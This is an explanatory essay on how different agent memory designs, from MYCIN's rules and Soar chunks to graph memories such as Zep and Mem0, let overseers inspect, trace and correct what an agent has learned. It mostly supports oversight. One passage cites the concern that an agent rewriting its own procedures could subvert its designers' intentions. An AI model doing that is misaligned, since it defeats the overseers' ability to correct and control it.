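# Which memory designs make an AI agent's knowledge inspectable and editable

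## What it means to inspect and edit an agent's memory

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, over many steps. Today it usually consists of a language model (a neural network that continues text) connected to tools such as a search engine or a company's accounting software. Agent memory is whatever the program keeps from earlier steps or sessions that can change what it does later. Designers have stored it as if-then rules, graphs of facts, logs of events, notes in ordinary language, and numbers inside a neural network. Inspecting a memory means finding out what it holds and where that came from. Editing it means correcting or removing something, expecting the agent to then act differently. How much of either a person can do depends a good deal on how the memory is stored.

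Agents need a separate memory because language models are stateless. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The text in its context window serves as the agent's working memory, and anything that drops out of the window is lost unless another part of the program has saved it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that rediscovers the same directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The paper also reports results from MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks depend on one another across sessions. Agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while agents with only a long context window completed roughly 45%.

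Du writes the working of such an agent as two equations, slightly simplified here:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*, such as a message or tool output. The function *R* retrieves whatever seems relevant to *x* from the memory *M*. The policy π, usually the language model, then picks an action *a* based on the input, the retrieved material and the current goals *g*. Afterwards, the function *U* updates the memory using the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward *r*. Besides adding entries, *U* may summarise them, merge duplicates, resolve contradictions or delete entries.

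Inspecting an agent's memory is harder than opening a file because the model acts on *R*(*M*, *x*), a selection from *M*. Someone who reads all of *M* still doesn't know which parts the model saw when it acted. The agent's actions also affect what *U* writes, which affects later actions, so one mistake can lead to more. Du warns that a single bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

### Why an overseer would want to look

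An overseer here is anyone answerable for what the agent does, whether its user, a manager, an auditor or the developer. The most ordinary reason to inspect an agent's memory is that facts go out of date. Du notes that stale recall can be worse than no recall. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test in which, once the facts had changed, an agent that only appended to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. A memory in which the newest entry replaces the old one also scored 0.21, so overwriting didn't help in this test. This is a single test reported second-hand, so the size of the gap shouldn't carry much weight.

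Overseers also have reason to inspect and edit an agent's memory when people ask a company to delete what the agent has stored about them, or when company policy limits what it may keep. Safety is another reason, especially for memory that holds procedures. Sumers and colleagues consider it significantly riskier to let an agent rewrite its procedures than to let it record facts or events, because a new procedure can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

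Consumer products now offer some of this access. Bonifacic (2026), in *How to edit Claude's memory*, explains that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude can edit or delete remembered items, which serve as context for later prompts. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes a similar page for Google's assistant. Gemini lists the major details it has gathered about the user and keeps a dated history of changes. The user can rewrite or delete any line. These controls have limits. The list may omit minor details, and users have to delete the chats those details came from separately, through another menu. Turning memory off stops new entries but doesn't remove old ones.

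### Dana, Eli and invoice 118

To compare designs, suppose an office agent routes invoices and has learned that Dana approves those from one supplier. On 1 March Eli takes over these approvals, but nobody tells the agent. On 3 March it sends invoice 118 to Dana. On 5 March someone tells it about Eli, but by then it has written itself the note "Dana approves hardware purchases".

The fact changed on 1 March, and the agent learned of the change on 5 March. Sending invoice 118 to Dana was therefore wrong given how the office worked by then, but reasonable given what the agent had in memory, and an auditor would want to be able to distinguish the two. The note is harder to deal with. It doesn't name the supplier, so a keyword search for the supplier will miss it. It is also broader than the fact it was based on, so whether it is now false depends on whether Dana still approves hardware from any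 other supplier.

The agent could hold its knowledge about Dana in several ways:

- A production rule is an if-then statement that fires when its conditions match the current situation: if an invoice comes from this supplier, send it to Dana.
- A semantic graph stores facts as nodes joined by labelled links, here "supplier's invoices, approved by, Dana".
- An episodic store is a time-ordered record of particular events the agent took part in. It might contain no general statement about Dana, only the occasions on which she approved something.
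- Condensed memory is a summary, lesson or rule that a language model has distilled from raw records. The note about hardware is one. Researchers call the rewriting step consolidation.
- A differentiable memory is a store of numbers that a neural network reads and writes by operations trainable with gradients, meaning that training can adjust them little by little to reduce the network's errors.
- Parametric memory is knowledge held in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. An agent with this kind of memory might simply tend to pick Dana, with no entry anywhere that mentions her.

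### Where the names come from

Two of the names, "episodic memory" and "semantic memory", come from psychology. In March 1971 Endel Tulving attended a conference in Pittsburgh where three papers on language understanding used the term "semantic memory", borrowed from Ross Quillian's 1966 dissertation. Tulving recalled in 1987 that the speakers did not seem to be talking about the kind of memory psychologists had studied since the 1880s, which left that older kind without a name. He chose "episodic", having come across the word "nonepisodic" in a book by S. Munsat. In a 1972 chapter, he described episodic memory as concerning personal events and their relations in time and space, and semantic memory as organised knowledge about words and other symbols, their meanings and relations, and the rules for manipulating them.

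Tulving was cautious about taking the division between episodic and semantic memory literally. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* quotes his remark that he spoke of two stores mainly for convenience, and Renoult and Rugg (2020), in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, stress that he considered the two interdependent from 1972 onward. He later changed the concept of episodic memory considerably, and in *Origin of Autonoesis in Episodic Memory* he ties it to consciously re-experiencing one's own past. An agent's log of dated events fits the 1972 definition, but calling it episodic in that sense doesn't imply that the agent re-experiences anything.

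Agent builders took the separation more literally. Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of mechanisms on which people build agents for different tasks. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a working memory and three long-term symbolic stores. Procedural memory holds production rules, some of which Soar compiles from its own problem-solving. Semantic memory holds what the agent "knows", as graphs. Episodic memory holds what it "remembers", as snapshots of working memory that the architecture saves automatically after every decision. A rule fires when its conditions match exactly, whereas a query to the semantic or episodic store returns only the concept or episode that best matches the cue. So even in an agent made largely of readable symbols, a person can't use the agent's own retrieval mechanisms to list everything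 in its memory.

Sumers and colleagues applied this scheme to language agents in their CoALA framework. Working memory is a data structure that persists across calls to the model, and the program builds each prompt from part of it. Episodic memory stores experience from earlier decision cycles. Semantic memory stores knowledge about the world and the agent itself, including conclusions the model has drawn. For instance, after failing at a household task, the Reflexion agent can store the lesson that the kitchen has no dishwasher. Procedural memory consists of the agent's program code and the model's weights.

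Because the weights count as procedural memory, an overseer can't assume that all procedural memory is readable. In Soar, it consists of rules that a person can read one by one, but in a language agent it includes both readable code and billions of parameters that Sumers and colleagues call uninterpretable. They also observed in 2023 that research had concentrated on adding to memory, while modifying and deleting remained understudied.

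### Three forms of storage, and a claim about one of them

CoALA sorts memories mostly by what they are for, while *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by what they are made of. Token-level memory consists of explicit, separate units outside the model's parameters, which a program can fetch and revise individually. The units are usually text but can also be images or audio. Parametric memory is stored in the parameters, and latent memory in the model's internal vectors, such as the cache of intermediate results that a model keeps while it processes a text. Rules, graphs, event logs and notes are all token-level. Differentiable memories are mostly latent, although some store what they learn in weights that keep changing during use.

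Hu and colleagues describe token-level memory as "typically transparent, easy to edit, and straightforward to interpret". They add that overseers can audit it and trace an agent's decisions back to particular memory units, which makes it suitable for legal and compliance work. They say that adding knowledge to a model's own weights takes costly retraining and tends to damage older knowledge. They consider the low readability of latent memory partly an advantage because it protects privacy.

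The claim is based on the units being explicit, which is a good reason to expect that a person can read an item and change it. It is a weaker reason to expect that the person can find every relevant item, or that the agent will act on the changed one. For example, "Dana approves hardware purchases" is a token-level memory that is easy to read, but it can still cause the agent to misroute invoices after someone has corrected the original fact.

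### Five tests

The claim is easier to check in parts. On 5 March an overseer could put these questions to the office agent's memory, whatever its design:

1. Can one ask for everything the agent holds on a subject?
2. Can one see where an item came from and which decisions used it?
3. Can one change that item alone?
4. Does the change reach what the agent derived from it?
5. Does behaviour follow?

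Finding everything a memory holds on a subject requires a complete query, which returns every matching record and not only the closest ones. Much agent memory doesn't support this. A common design turns each record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then returns the few records nearest to the question. Du points out that such a store can answer "what's most similar?" but loses the relations between records, whereas a database or a graph can retrieve, for example, all the failures of one service in the last seven days. If the office agent returns its five nearest records about the supplier and the hardware note isn't among them, the overseer has learned very little about whether the note exists.

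Tracing an item requires provenance, the recorded source, time and processing steps behind it. It also requires a record of how the item was later used. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a memory item may support a claim, shape a plan, fill in a value that the agent passes to a tool, update another memory, or justify a final answer. The program has to log these uses when they happen. Without such records, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), an auditor can inspect only the memory's current value and must guess which record caused a past action. That survey counts 88 works on audit and judges them shallow. Suppose the office agent overwrites "Dana" with "Eli" on 5 March. Anyone checking invoice 118 a month later will find a memory that names Eli and an invoice that went to Dana, with nothing to connect them.

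A local edit changes one stored item and leaves unrelated items as they were. For example, replacing Dana with Eli for this supplier should not change anything else the agent knows about Dana. This looks trivial for a line of text but is a research problem for knowledge stored in weights. Hu and colleagues list editing methods designed to disturb neighbouring knowledge as little as possible.

Propagation means carrying a correction or deletion through to everything derived from the changed item. This is in tension with the demand for a local edit, because the overseer wants dependent items updated and unrelated items left alone, and someone has to decide which items are dependent. The hardware note depends on the old fact and needs review. The record that invoice 118 went to Dana on 3 March must stay unchanged, because the invoice did go to Dana. Without provenance, a person or program has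 little evidence for telling the two cases apart.

Causal use is the degree to which changing a stored item changes what the agent does. In the notation above, one measures it by comparing the actions that π chooses with the memory *M* and with a copy *M′* that differs in a single item, keeping the input and goals fixed. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the comparison needs many runs with each memory. *Always-On Agents* mentions an early tool, a "memory sandbox" from 2023, that let users trace how an edit changed later behaviour.

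Reading the store can't replace that experiment, because a model can have the right sentence in its context window and still act against it. Suppose the next invoice from the supplier still goes to Dana after the correction. The hardware note may be causing this, or the new entry may have no effect on the model. Deleting the note and running the same invoice again several times would help show which explanation is right.

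## Production rules, or knowledge as if-then statements

A rule system consists of production rules, a working memory that holds the facts of the current case, and an interpreter, the program that applies the rules to the facts. In each cycle, the interpreter compares the conditions of every rule with working memory, chooses one rule whose conditions hold, and fires it by carrying out its action. The action usually changes working memory, so different rules may match in the next cycle.

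The office agent's knowledge about Dana could take this form:

```
Rule 1
IF    an invoice is waiting for an approver
AND   it comes from the supplier
THEN  send it to Dana

Rule 2
IF    an invoice is waiting for an approver
THEN  send it to the office manager
```

When invoice 118 arrives, both rules match. Designers often give priority to the rule with more conditions, so Rule 1 fires. The invoice goes to Dana and its status changes from "waiting" to "sent", so neither rule matches any longer. On 5 March someone replaces "Dana" with "Eli" in Rule 1, and the supplier's next invoice goes to Eli. The correction is certain to take effect whenever Rule 1 matches and is chosen, because the interpreter only applies rules, whereas a language model with "Eli" in its context window might not act on the correction.

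As Laird explains, Soar instead fires all matching rules in parallel and chooses among operators, the possible actions that rules propose. One rule would propose sending the invoice to Dana, another would rate that proposal above sending it to the office manager, and a third would send the email once Soar had selected the operator. An overseer who wants to know why Dana gets these invoices may therefore have to read several rules.

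### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN was a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on which organism was causing an infection and which antibiotic to give. It worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could identify one and checked whether their conditions held, either by applying other rules or by asking the doctor. Most conclusions had a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the evidence supported them.

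*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces part of a consultation with MYCIN. When MYCIN asked its fifteenth question, whether the patient had acquired the infection in hospital, the doctor typed WHY and MYCIN displayed Rule 37. It had already established that the organism was a gram-negative rod and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the infection came from outside the hospital, the rule would give strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY went up one level to Rule 3, which required the family to identify the organism. The HOW command went down a level to show what supported a conclusion. MYCIN cited Rule 27 for the claim that the organism was facultative. For the gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor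 had answered.

MYCIN could answer because it recorded each consultation in a history tree. Each node represented a goal and listed the question MYCIN had asked or the rules it had tried, along with the condition that had stopped each failed rule. The doctor could therefore also find out why MYCIN had not reached a conclusion. In terms of the five tests, the history tree provided provenance for each deduced fact and a log of where MYCIN had used it.

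MYCIN could also find every rule that matched a query. The rules used about 60 basic functions, each with a template that described its slots. To find every rule that could conclude that an organism was *Neisseria*, the program searched its list of rules about identity and kept those with that name in the value slot. An overseer of the office agent could use the same method to list every rule that sends something to Dana. MYCIN also used the templates to translate its rules from the programming language LISP into English, so the doctor read a translation of the code that the program ran.

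Scott and colleagues wrote what they knew about MYCIN's interpreter into the explanation routines by hand, rather than try to have the program read the interpreter's code. A programmer who changed the interpreter without updating those routines could have made the explanations wrong.

### Finding a missing rule with TEIRESIAS

Being able to read a chain of rules doesn't mean being able to repair it, especially for a doctor who can't program. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that guided an expert through both tasks, and includes the transcript of a session from December 1975.

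MYCIN had named two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and reported that two others, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a *Proteus*, were missing. TEIRESIAS first traced the wrong answer to Rule 184, which gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a gram-negative, facultative rod whose category (meaning its family) is unknown. The expert accepted the rule but objected that the category was unknown, since MYCIN should have concluded that it was Enterobacteriaceae.

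TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that might have led to that conclusion. Rule 116 had failed because it requires an unknown gram stain, and Rule 50 because it requires an infection acquired in hospital. The expert confirmed that both rules were correct and that neither should have fired for this patient. A rule was therefore missing, so TEIRESIAS prompted him for one that would conclude Enterobacteriaceae in this case.

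The expert typed the new rule in English: if the infection is primary bacteremia (an infection of the bloodstream) and the site is one of the sterile sites, there is evidence of 0.8 for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS had no parser and worked mostly from keywords, and it turned his two conditions into four. One of the spurious conditions required that the patient had caught the infection in hospital, which would have stopped the rule from firing for the very patient it was added for. The expert noticed because TEIRESIAS translated its version back into English for his approval. He fixed it with a few editing commands, one of which he applied to the wrong condition and had to undo.

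TEIRESIAS also compared the draft with the existing rules. Most rules about an organism's category that mention the infection and the site also mention the portal of entry, where the organism entered the body. So TEIRESIAS proposed adding the gastrointestinal tract, the portal on file for this patient, and the expert agreed. After he typed a reason for the change, TEIRESIAS stored the rule as Rule 383 and reran the consultation with the saved answers. The new results no longer included *Pseudomonas*, and they included both missing organisms because another rule used the category, now known, to suggest them. Anyone who later looked up Rule 383 would see its author, its date, the reason for it and the patient who prompted it. Davis required reasons because MYCIN's experts had occasionally come across old rules that seemed to make very little sense.

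The session was a demonstration in which Davis created the error himself by deleting a rule, chosen to show off many of the program's features. The transcript addresses the expert as "Dr. Davis". The session shows that a person can trace a wrong answer to its cause through readable rules, but not how often a practising doctor would succeed. The rerun also covered only one patient, while Rule 383 would apply to every later patient who met its conditions.

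The repair removed a wrong conclusion of Rule 184 without changing the rule's text. Rule 184 depends on the category being unknown, so any new rule about categories can stop it from firing. The side effect was welcome here, but in general, editing one rule can change when others fire, and an editor won't notice this from the text unless they happen to read the right rules together.

### Six thousand rules at Digital

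Such interactions cause more trouble as the number of rules and the pace of change increase. Digital Equipment Corporation used a rule system called XCON to configure the computers it sold. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it became increasingly difficult to change.

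Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues at AT&T, where some products changed nearly as fast as Digital's, agreed in 1993. Their paper, *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, describes XCON's most serious drawback as the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid. The product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so Digital divided the rules into modules and let its maintainers specialise. An editor could presumably still read any individual rule, but it had become hard to know how changing one would affect the rest.

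Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and writing XCON's successor in it. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to make maintenance easier while that work was still going on, so their paper doesn't show whether RIME solved the problem.

AT&T moved most of the knowledge out of production rules. Its configurator, PROSE, held descriptions of what each product may contain, and a general reasoning program checked them. For example, one equipment shelf has seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack share, so the limit on one kind is seven minus the number of the other. The program flagged many contradictory descriptions when developers loaded them, before any customer placed an order. Wright and colleagues say this checking helped maintenance greatly, but they built the system and gave no figures when comparing it with XCON.

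### The reasons behind the rules

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, came to doubt how much they explained. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that the critique he published ten years earlier began with a puzzle from 1975, a rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under seven. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. The usual reason is that the drug can permanently discolour teeth that are still forming. A doctor who knows this can judge whether a dangerous infection justifies breaking the rule, but MYCIN's WHY command would only have displayed the rule again.

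The rule writers left some of their knowledge implicit in how they arranged the rules. Clancey gives the example of a rule that checks the patient's age before it checks for alcoholism. The order keeps MYCIN from asking about a small child's drinking, but no rule states that small children are rarely alcoholics. Swapping the two conditions would leave the rule logically the same but make the program's questions worse.

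Clancey distinguished a rule's support, the causal and social facts that justify it, from strategy, the procedure for deciding what to ask or try next. A third element, structure, is the vocabulary of relations that the strategy uses to find the relevant facts. MYCIN's rules mixed strategy with medical knowledge and mostly left out the support. Missing support would also matter in the office. Rule 1 doesn't record whether Dana approves the supplier's invoices because she holds the hardware budget or because she once covered for a colleague. If the budget moves to Eli, an overseer has reason to look for other rules that need changing only if Dana's approval role came from the budget.

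NEOMYCIN, under way by the autumn of 1979, was Clancey's attempt at a remedy. It separated medical facts from the diagnostic procedure and expressed the procedure in metarules, which are rules about how to use other knowledge. An overseer could then read the strategy directly instead of inferring it from the order of conditions. Clancey later noticed a drawback to making metarules more specific. Suppose a metarule has the program ask general questions before specific ones. Developers could replace it with the exact circumstances in which that order helps, such as when the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare. But the program would then have to check all those circumstances, and it would no longer apply the rule in situations the developers forgot to list.

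By 1993 he also thought a good justification should record what had been wrong with the previous version of a rule in use, whereas he had earlier thought of it as an objective proof that the rule is correct. The reason stored with Rule 383 is close to such a record. It says that MYCIN had failed to conclude the category and that Rule 184 had misfired as a result, but gives no medical argument for the rule. A maintainer who wants to remove Rule 383 can tell from this which case to rerun first.

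### Rules that Soar learns by itself

People wrote the rules in MYCIN and XCON. Soar agents can also create their own through a mechanism called chunking, which is off by default. Learning starts with an impasse, when the agent's rules don't settle what to do. Laird describes several kinds of impasse: no rule proposes an operator, the rules propose several without ranking them, or the agent has selected an operator but doesn't know how to carry it out. Soar then sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse, and the agent works on it with the same kind of rules.

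Suppose the office agent runs on Soar and has two proposals, to send an invoice to Dana or to the office manager, with nothing to rank them. In the subgoal, it retrieves from semantic memory the fact that Dana approves this supplier's invoices, and it ranks Dana first. When this result reaches the original decision, Soar traces back through the rules that fired in the subgoal and collects the conditions that tested information from outside it. Soar then replaces particular objects with variables where the reasoning allows and adds the resulting rule, called a chunk, to procedural memory. The next such invoice causes no impasse, because the chunk ranks Dana first in one step.

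A user can print a chunk, which is a rule that Soar has learned, and trace where it came from. The manual page for Soar's *explain* command gives the example of a chunk that an agent learned while moving toy blocks with a gripper. The chunk has 14 conditions and two actions and condenses five rule firings, which the user can go through one at a time. For each condition, the command shows whether the matching fact came from outside the subgoal or, if not, which rule firing created it. A separate screen flags known risks, such as reasoning that relied on a fact being absent. However, the user has to turn on recording first, and Soar does not yet implement a function meant to show where certain constraints came from.

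#### Can a chunk outlive the fact behind it?

On 5 March someone corrects the semantic memory to show that Eli now approves the supplier's invoices. This needn't change the chunk. According to the Soar manual chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, facts that an agent retrieves directly into a subgoal are local to it, and the chunk's conditions include only information from outside the subgoal. The chunk therefore fires whether or not the fact about Dana is still in memory. Because the chunk prevents the impasse, the agent doesn't look the fact up again. It would keep choosing Dana even though the overseer would find the semantic memory correct.

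The chunk may also be too general. The retrieved fact concerned one supplier, and if no other condition in the chunk mentions that supplier, the agent could start preferring Dana for every supplier's invoices. The manual warns of both problems and recommends retrieving the fact before the subgoal begins, so that it becomes a condition of the chunk. The chunk then stops matching once the retrieved approver is Eli. The agent loses some of the speed gained from chunking, because it has to retrieve the fact every time.

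Some designers want chunks to be independent of the facts behind them. For example, an agent that learns a task from instructions shouldn't have to look them up each time it repeats the task. The manual describes how to achieve this by retrieving the instructions inside the subgoal. Soar can't determine from the retrieval alone whether the designer meant the fact to be needed only during learning or to be a lasting condition.

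Soar handles conclusions in working memory better. If a rule only elaborates on the situation or proposes an operator, Soar withdraws what the rule added as soon as its conditions stop matching, which is a simple form of truth maintenance. Changes made by carrying out an operator stay. When learning is off, Soar also builds temporary rules called justifications and removes them once their conditions no longer match, but it doesn't remove chunks this way. Soar's statistics include the number of chunks that tested knowledge from long-term memory, so an overseer can find out whether an agent has any. If recording was on, they could then look for the retrieval in each chunk's history.

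#### Fewer rules, and faster ones

Earlier versions of chunking copied most values literally into the rules they learned. According to Soar's manual, an arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules under version 9.4, many of them tied to particular digits. Version 9.6 uses explanation-based behavior summarization, which analyses why each rule matched as well as what it matched, and the same agent learns 8 rules. Eight rules are much easier to inspect, but the analysis behind them is complicated enough that the developers built the explain command to compensate. A mistake in one of the eight would also affect many more calculations than a mistake in a rule tied to particular digits.

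Learned rules can be slow as well as numerous. In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom replaced chunking in an older version of Soar with a standard form of explanation-based learning, which likewise compresses solved problems into rules. To find a six-step path across a grid, the agent took about eight times as long with its learned rules as without learning, and for a seven-step path it took about eighty times as long. When the agent had to place four queens on a board so that none attacked another, it ran out of memory before it could finish learning.

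This happened because the learning method, to make the new rule more general, left out the rules the agent had used to prefer one direction over another while solving a grid problem. With those rules, the agent had looked at few paths. Without them, the new rule was a chain of conditions of the form "this point is next to that one", and the matcher had to try every combination. In one rule, the number of partial matches rose from 4 to 16, 64, 255, 1,011 and finally 3,989, roughly quadrupling with each step.

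Kim and Rosenbloom changed the algorithm so that learned rules keep the guidance and structure of the original reasoning. They proved that matching such a rule produces no more partial matches than the original problem solving did. In the corresponding new rule, no condition had more than 4 partial matches, and the agent solved the grid problems in less than half the time it needed without learning. But the new rules consist of nested groups of conditions, which Kim and Rosenbloom call difficult to read. They had picked tasks already known to produce rules that are slow to match, so the slowdowns they reported are not typical. The number of rules seems to matter less, since they cite earlier work in which a system learned over a million rules and the computation needed for matching grew more slowly than the number of rules.

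### Explaining a decision by rerunning it

WHY and HOW assume that showing which rules fired explains a decision. In *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994), Johnson rejected this assumption for complex agents. He argued that such explanations contain too many implementation details and too little about the subject and the reasons for the design. He was working with TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot in which more than 6,000 rules fired during a typical run. A list of those rules is little help to a human pilot who wants to know why the agent launched a missile. The agent itself couldn't consult its rules, because Soar's designers deliberately hid them from its reasoning, just as people can't inspect their own memory processes.

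Johnson's program, Debrief, experimented on the decision instead. It reconstructed the situation in which the agent had acted, disconnected the decision-making from the flight simulator, and checked that the agent would make the same choice again. Then it removed facts one at a time and reran the choice. If the agent chose something else, the missing fact had mattered. For the decision to start using weapons, Debrief needed seven reruns, two to establish that the enemy aircraft was relevant and five to find out which of its attributes were. The explanation could include that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and what the agent might have done otherwise.

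This is a test of causal use applied to working memory. It takes little computation in a rule system, because one rerun per fact is enough when the rules fully determine the choice. Debrief also saved its findings as chunks and could reuse them for similar decisions. Its main limitation was that it could overlook the reason for an action when the agent acted because a fact was missing. There was then nothing to remove, unless the designers had explicitly recorded the gap as "unknown".

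US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried the system in an informal evaluation. Johnson reports, without giving figures, that they found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's behaviour and gaining confidence in it. The pilots often wanted to question the agent's beliefs as well as its actions, so he added questions about beliefs. Debrief's explanations are more useful for judging a decision than for correcting it, because they leave out which rules were involved. A developer who disagreed with the missile launch would still have to search the rules for the one to change.

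## Semantic graphs, or knowledge as linked facts

A production rule combines a fact with what to do about it. A semantic graph holds only the fact, and another part of the agent decides how to use it. Researchers call each fact a triple, because it consists of two nodes (people, things or concepts) and the labelled link between them. Zep's *Context Graph overview*, the documentation of a commercial memory service for agents, gives the example of Kendra, who loves Adidas shoes. The office agent's graph might contain these triples:

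```
supplier's invoices   approved by   Dana
hardware purchases    approved by   Dana
supplier              sells         hardware
Dana                  works in      purchasing
```

Many graphs also have a schema, which lists the permitted kinds of nodes and links, and what each kind of link may connect. If the schema requires "approved by" to point to a person, a program can reject "hardware purchases, approved by, Tuesday" before it enters the graph.

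Some graphs let an agent infer facts that aren't stored as links. Chen (2021), in *Score*, describes Scone, a knowledge base that Carnegie Mellon University has been developing since around 2003. If Scone has links for "birds are feathered" and "a chicken is a bird", it infers that chickens are feathered. To find everything a chicken inherits from, it marks the chicken node, then every node one "is a" link above it, and so on until there are no new nodes to mark. An overseer who changes a link at "bird" therefore also changes what the agent infers about chickens, even though the links at the chicken node look the same.

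### Asking for every match

A graph query is a pattern with blanks, and the program returns every fact that fits it. For example, "*?x*, approved by, Dana" returns both the supplier's invoices and the hardware purchases. The fact about hardware purchases is the agent's overly broad note, which a similarity search might have left out of its closest matches.

*Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (Nakos and Forbus, 2024) explains how one such query works. Companion is an architecture from Northwestern University whose agents start with a knowledge base of over 700,000 facts. An index lists the facts that mention each entity and the entity's position in each fact. For the query about Dana, the program would fetch all facts with "approved by" as the relation and all facts with Dana in the last position. It would then check each fact that appears in both lists against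 the whole pattern. Any fact that fits the pattern must be in both lists, so the method doesn't miss any.

Companion, however, stores some facts separately for speed, including the records of where facts came from, and a person can reach those only through predefined queries. More generally, a query finds only facts that the graph holds under the labels the query uses. If the agent recorded one approval as "signed off by", the pattern above won't find it. A query for every link to or from Dana, whatever its label, would find it as long as the graph has a single node for her.

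Soar's semantic memory is also a graph, but the agent searches it with a partial description and, as Laird explained, gets only the best match. If it searched for "a person who approves this supplier's invoices", it would get either Dana or Eli, even if the store contained both. Nakos and Forbus point out that a Soar agent also has to request each retrieval deliberately, through an operator, whereas Companion consults its knowledge base throughout planning and reasoning.

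### Microtheories and provenance in Companion

Companion groups its facts into microtheories, which are sets of mutually consistent facts that belong in the same context. For example, two incompatible models of physics can go in separate microtheories. One microtheory can inherit from another, so a company could keep general purchasing facts in one and have each office's microtheory inherit them.

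A query always runs in some microtheory and returns the facts stored there plus those it inherits, but not facts stored only in the microtheories that inherit from it. An overseer who asked about Dana in the company-wide microtheory would miss everything the agent had learned about Dana in a particular office, even though the query returned every fact available at the company-wide level. A microtheory also can't override the facts it inherits. If the company-wide microtheory contains the fact that Dana approves the supplier's invoices, an office where Eli approves them can't cancel it, and someone would have to move the fact down to the offices where it holds. Nakos and Forbus accept this restriction because it makes determining which facts are true in which context much easier.

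Companion's developers write much of its knowledge in files, but Companion did not originally record which file each fact came from. To correct a mistake, they either removed a whole microtheory or kept a copy of the last version of the file they had loaded, so that they knew which facts to remove. It was easy to forget to keep the copy.

Each fact now has at least one provenance event, which records a time and a source (a file, a web page or a conversation with a user). When someone reloads a corrected file, Companion creates a new event, retracts the old one and forgets any fact that has no other support. Suppose an approval list and an email both name Dana. If someone removes her from the list and reloads it, the fact stays in memory because the email still supports it. An overseer who suspects the edit failed can look up the remaining source and decide whether the email is out of date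 too. Conclusions the agent has already drawn from the fact are a separate problem.

Companion can also record two layers of reporting, such as a conversation and the file that contains its transcript. One application, SocialBot, answers questions about Northwestern's computer science department on Microsoft Teams. It copies the department's events page every night and replaces the previous version of a week's events with the new one, so its answers don't include old listings.

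However, the provenance system records when Companion stored a fact but not when it deleted one. If Companion ran the office agent and deleted the fact that Dana was the approver on 5 March, an auditor in April could see when it stored the fact about Eli but would find no record of the deletion. Nakos and Forbus list tracking deletions as future work.

### Graphs that language models build from conversation

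People wrote or checked most of Companion's starting knowledge. Agents based on language models usually have to build their graphs from incoming messages, without anyone checking the results. In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe how their company's service does this with its open-source graph engine, Graphiti.

Suppose someone writes to the office agent on 5 March, "Eli has been approving this supplier's invoices since 1 March." Zep first stores the message unchanged, as an episode. A language model then reads it with the four previous messages and extracts the entities. These always include the speaker, and here they also include Eli and the supplier's invoices. For each entity, Zep searches the graph for nodes with a similar name or shared words, and the model decides whether the entity duplicates one of those nodes. If it does, Zep keeps one node and gives it the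 most complete name.

Next, the model extracts facts, each linking two of the entities. It invents a short label for each fact and writes a sentence with the details. Zep looks for duplicates only among facts that link the same two entities, which is faster and avoids merging similar facts about different people. Finally, the model checks whether the new fact contradicts related ones. It should find that the graph still has Dana as the approver. Zep then gives Dana's link an end date instead of deleting it.

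Links and episodes point to each other, so an overseer can trace a wrong fact to the message behind it, or a mistaken message to everything the model extracted from it. These two-way references are more useful than an ordinary source reference because one bad message may have produced several bad links. Rasmussen and colleagues didn't test them.

Mem0, another memory system, has two versions that handle the correction differently (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, *Mem0*, 2025). In the basic version, which stores facts as text, a language model compares each new fact with the ten most similar memories, then adds a memory, updates one, deletes one or does nothing. The model is supposed to delete memories that the new fact contradicts, so Dana's entry would probably disappear. The graph version keeps her link but marks it as invalid.

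Mem0's graph version reuses an existing node for a new entity if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is too low or too high, a query can work correctly and still give a bad answer. With a low threshold, two employees called Dana could become one person, and a query about either would return facts about both. With a high threshold, "Dana" and "Dana from purchasing" might stay separate even though they are the same person, and a query about one node would miss the facts stored on the other.

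The graph version of Mem0 scored only about 2% higher overall than the basic version on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. For an overseer, the stronger reason to prefer the graph version is that it keeps outdated links.

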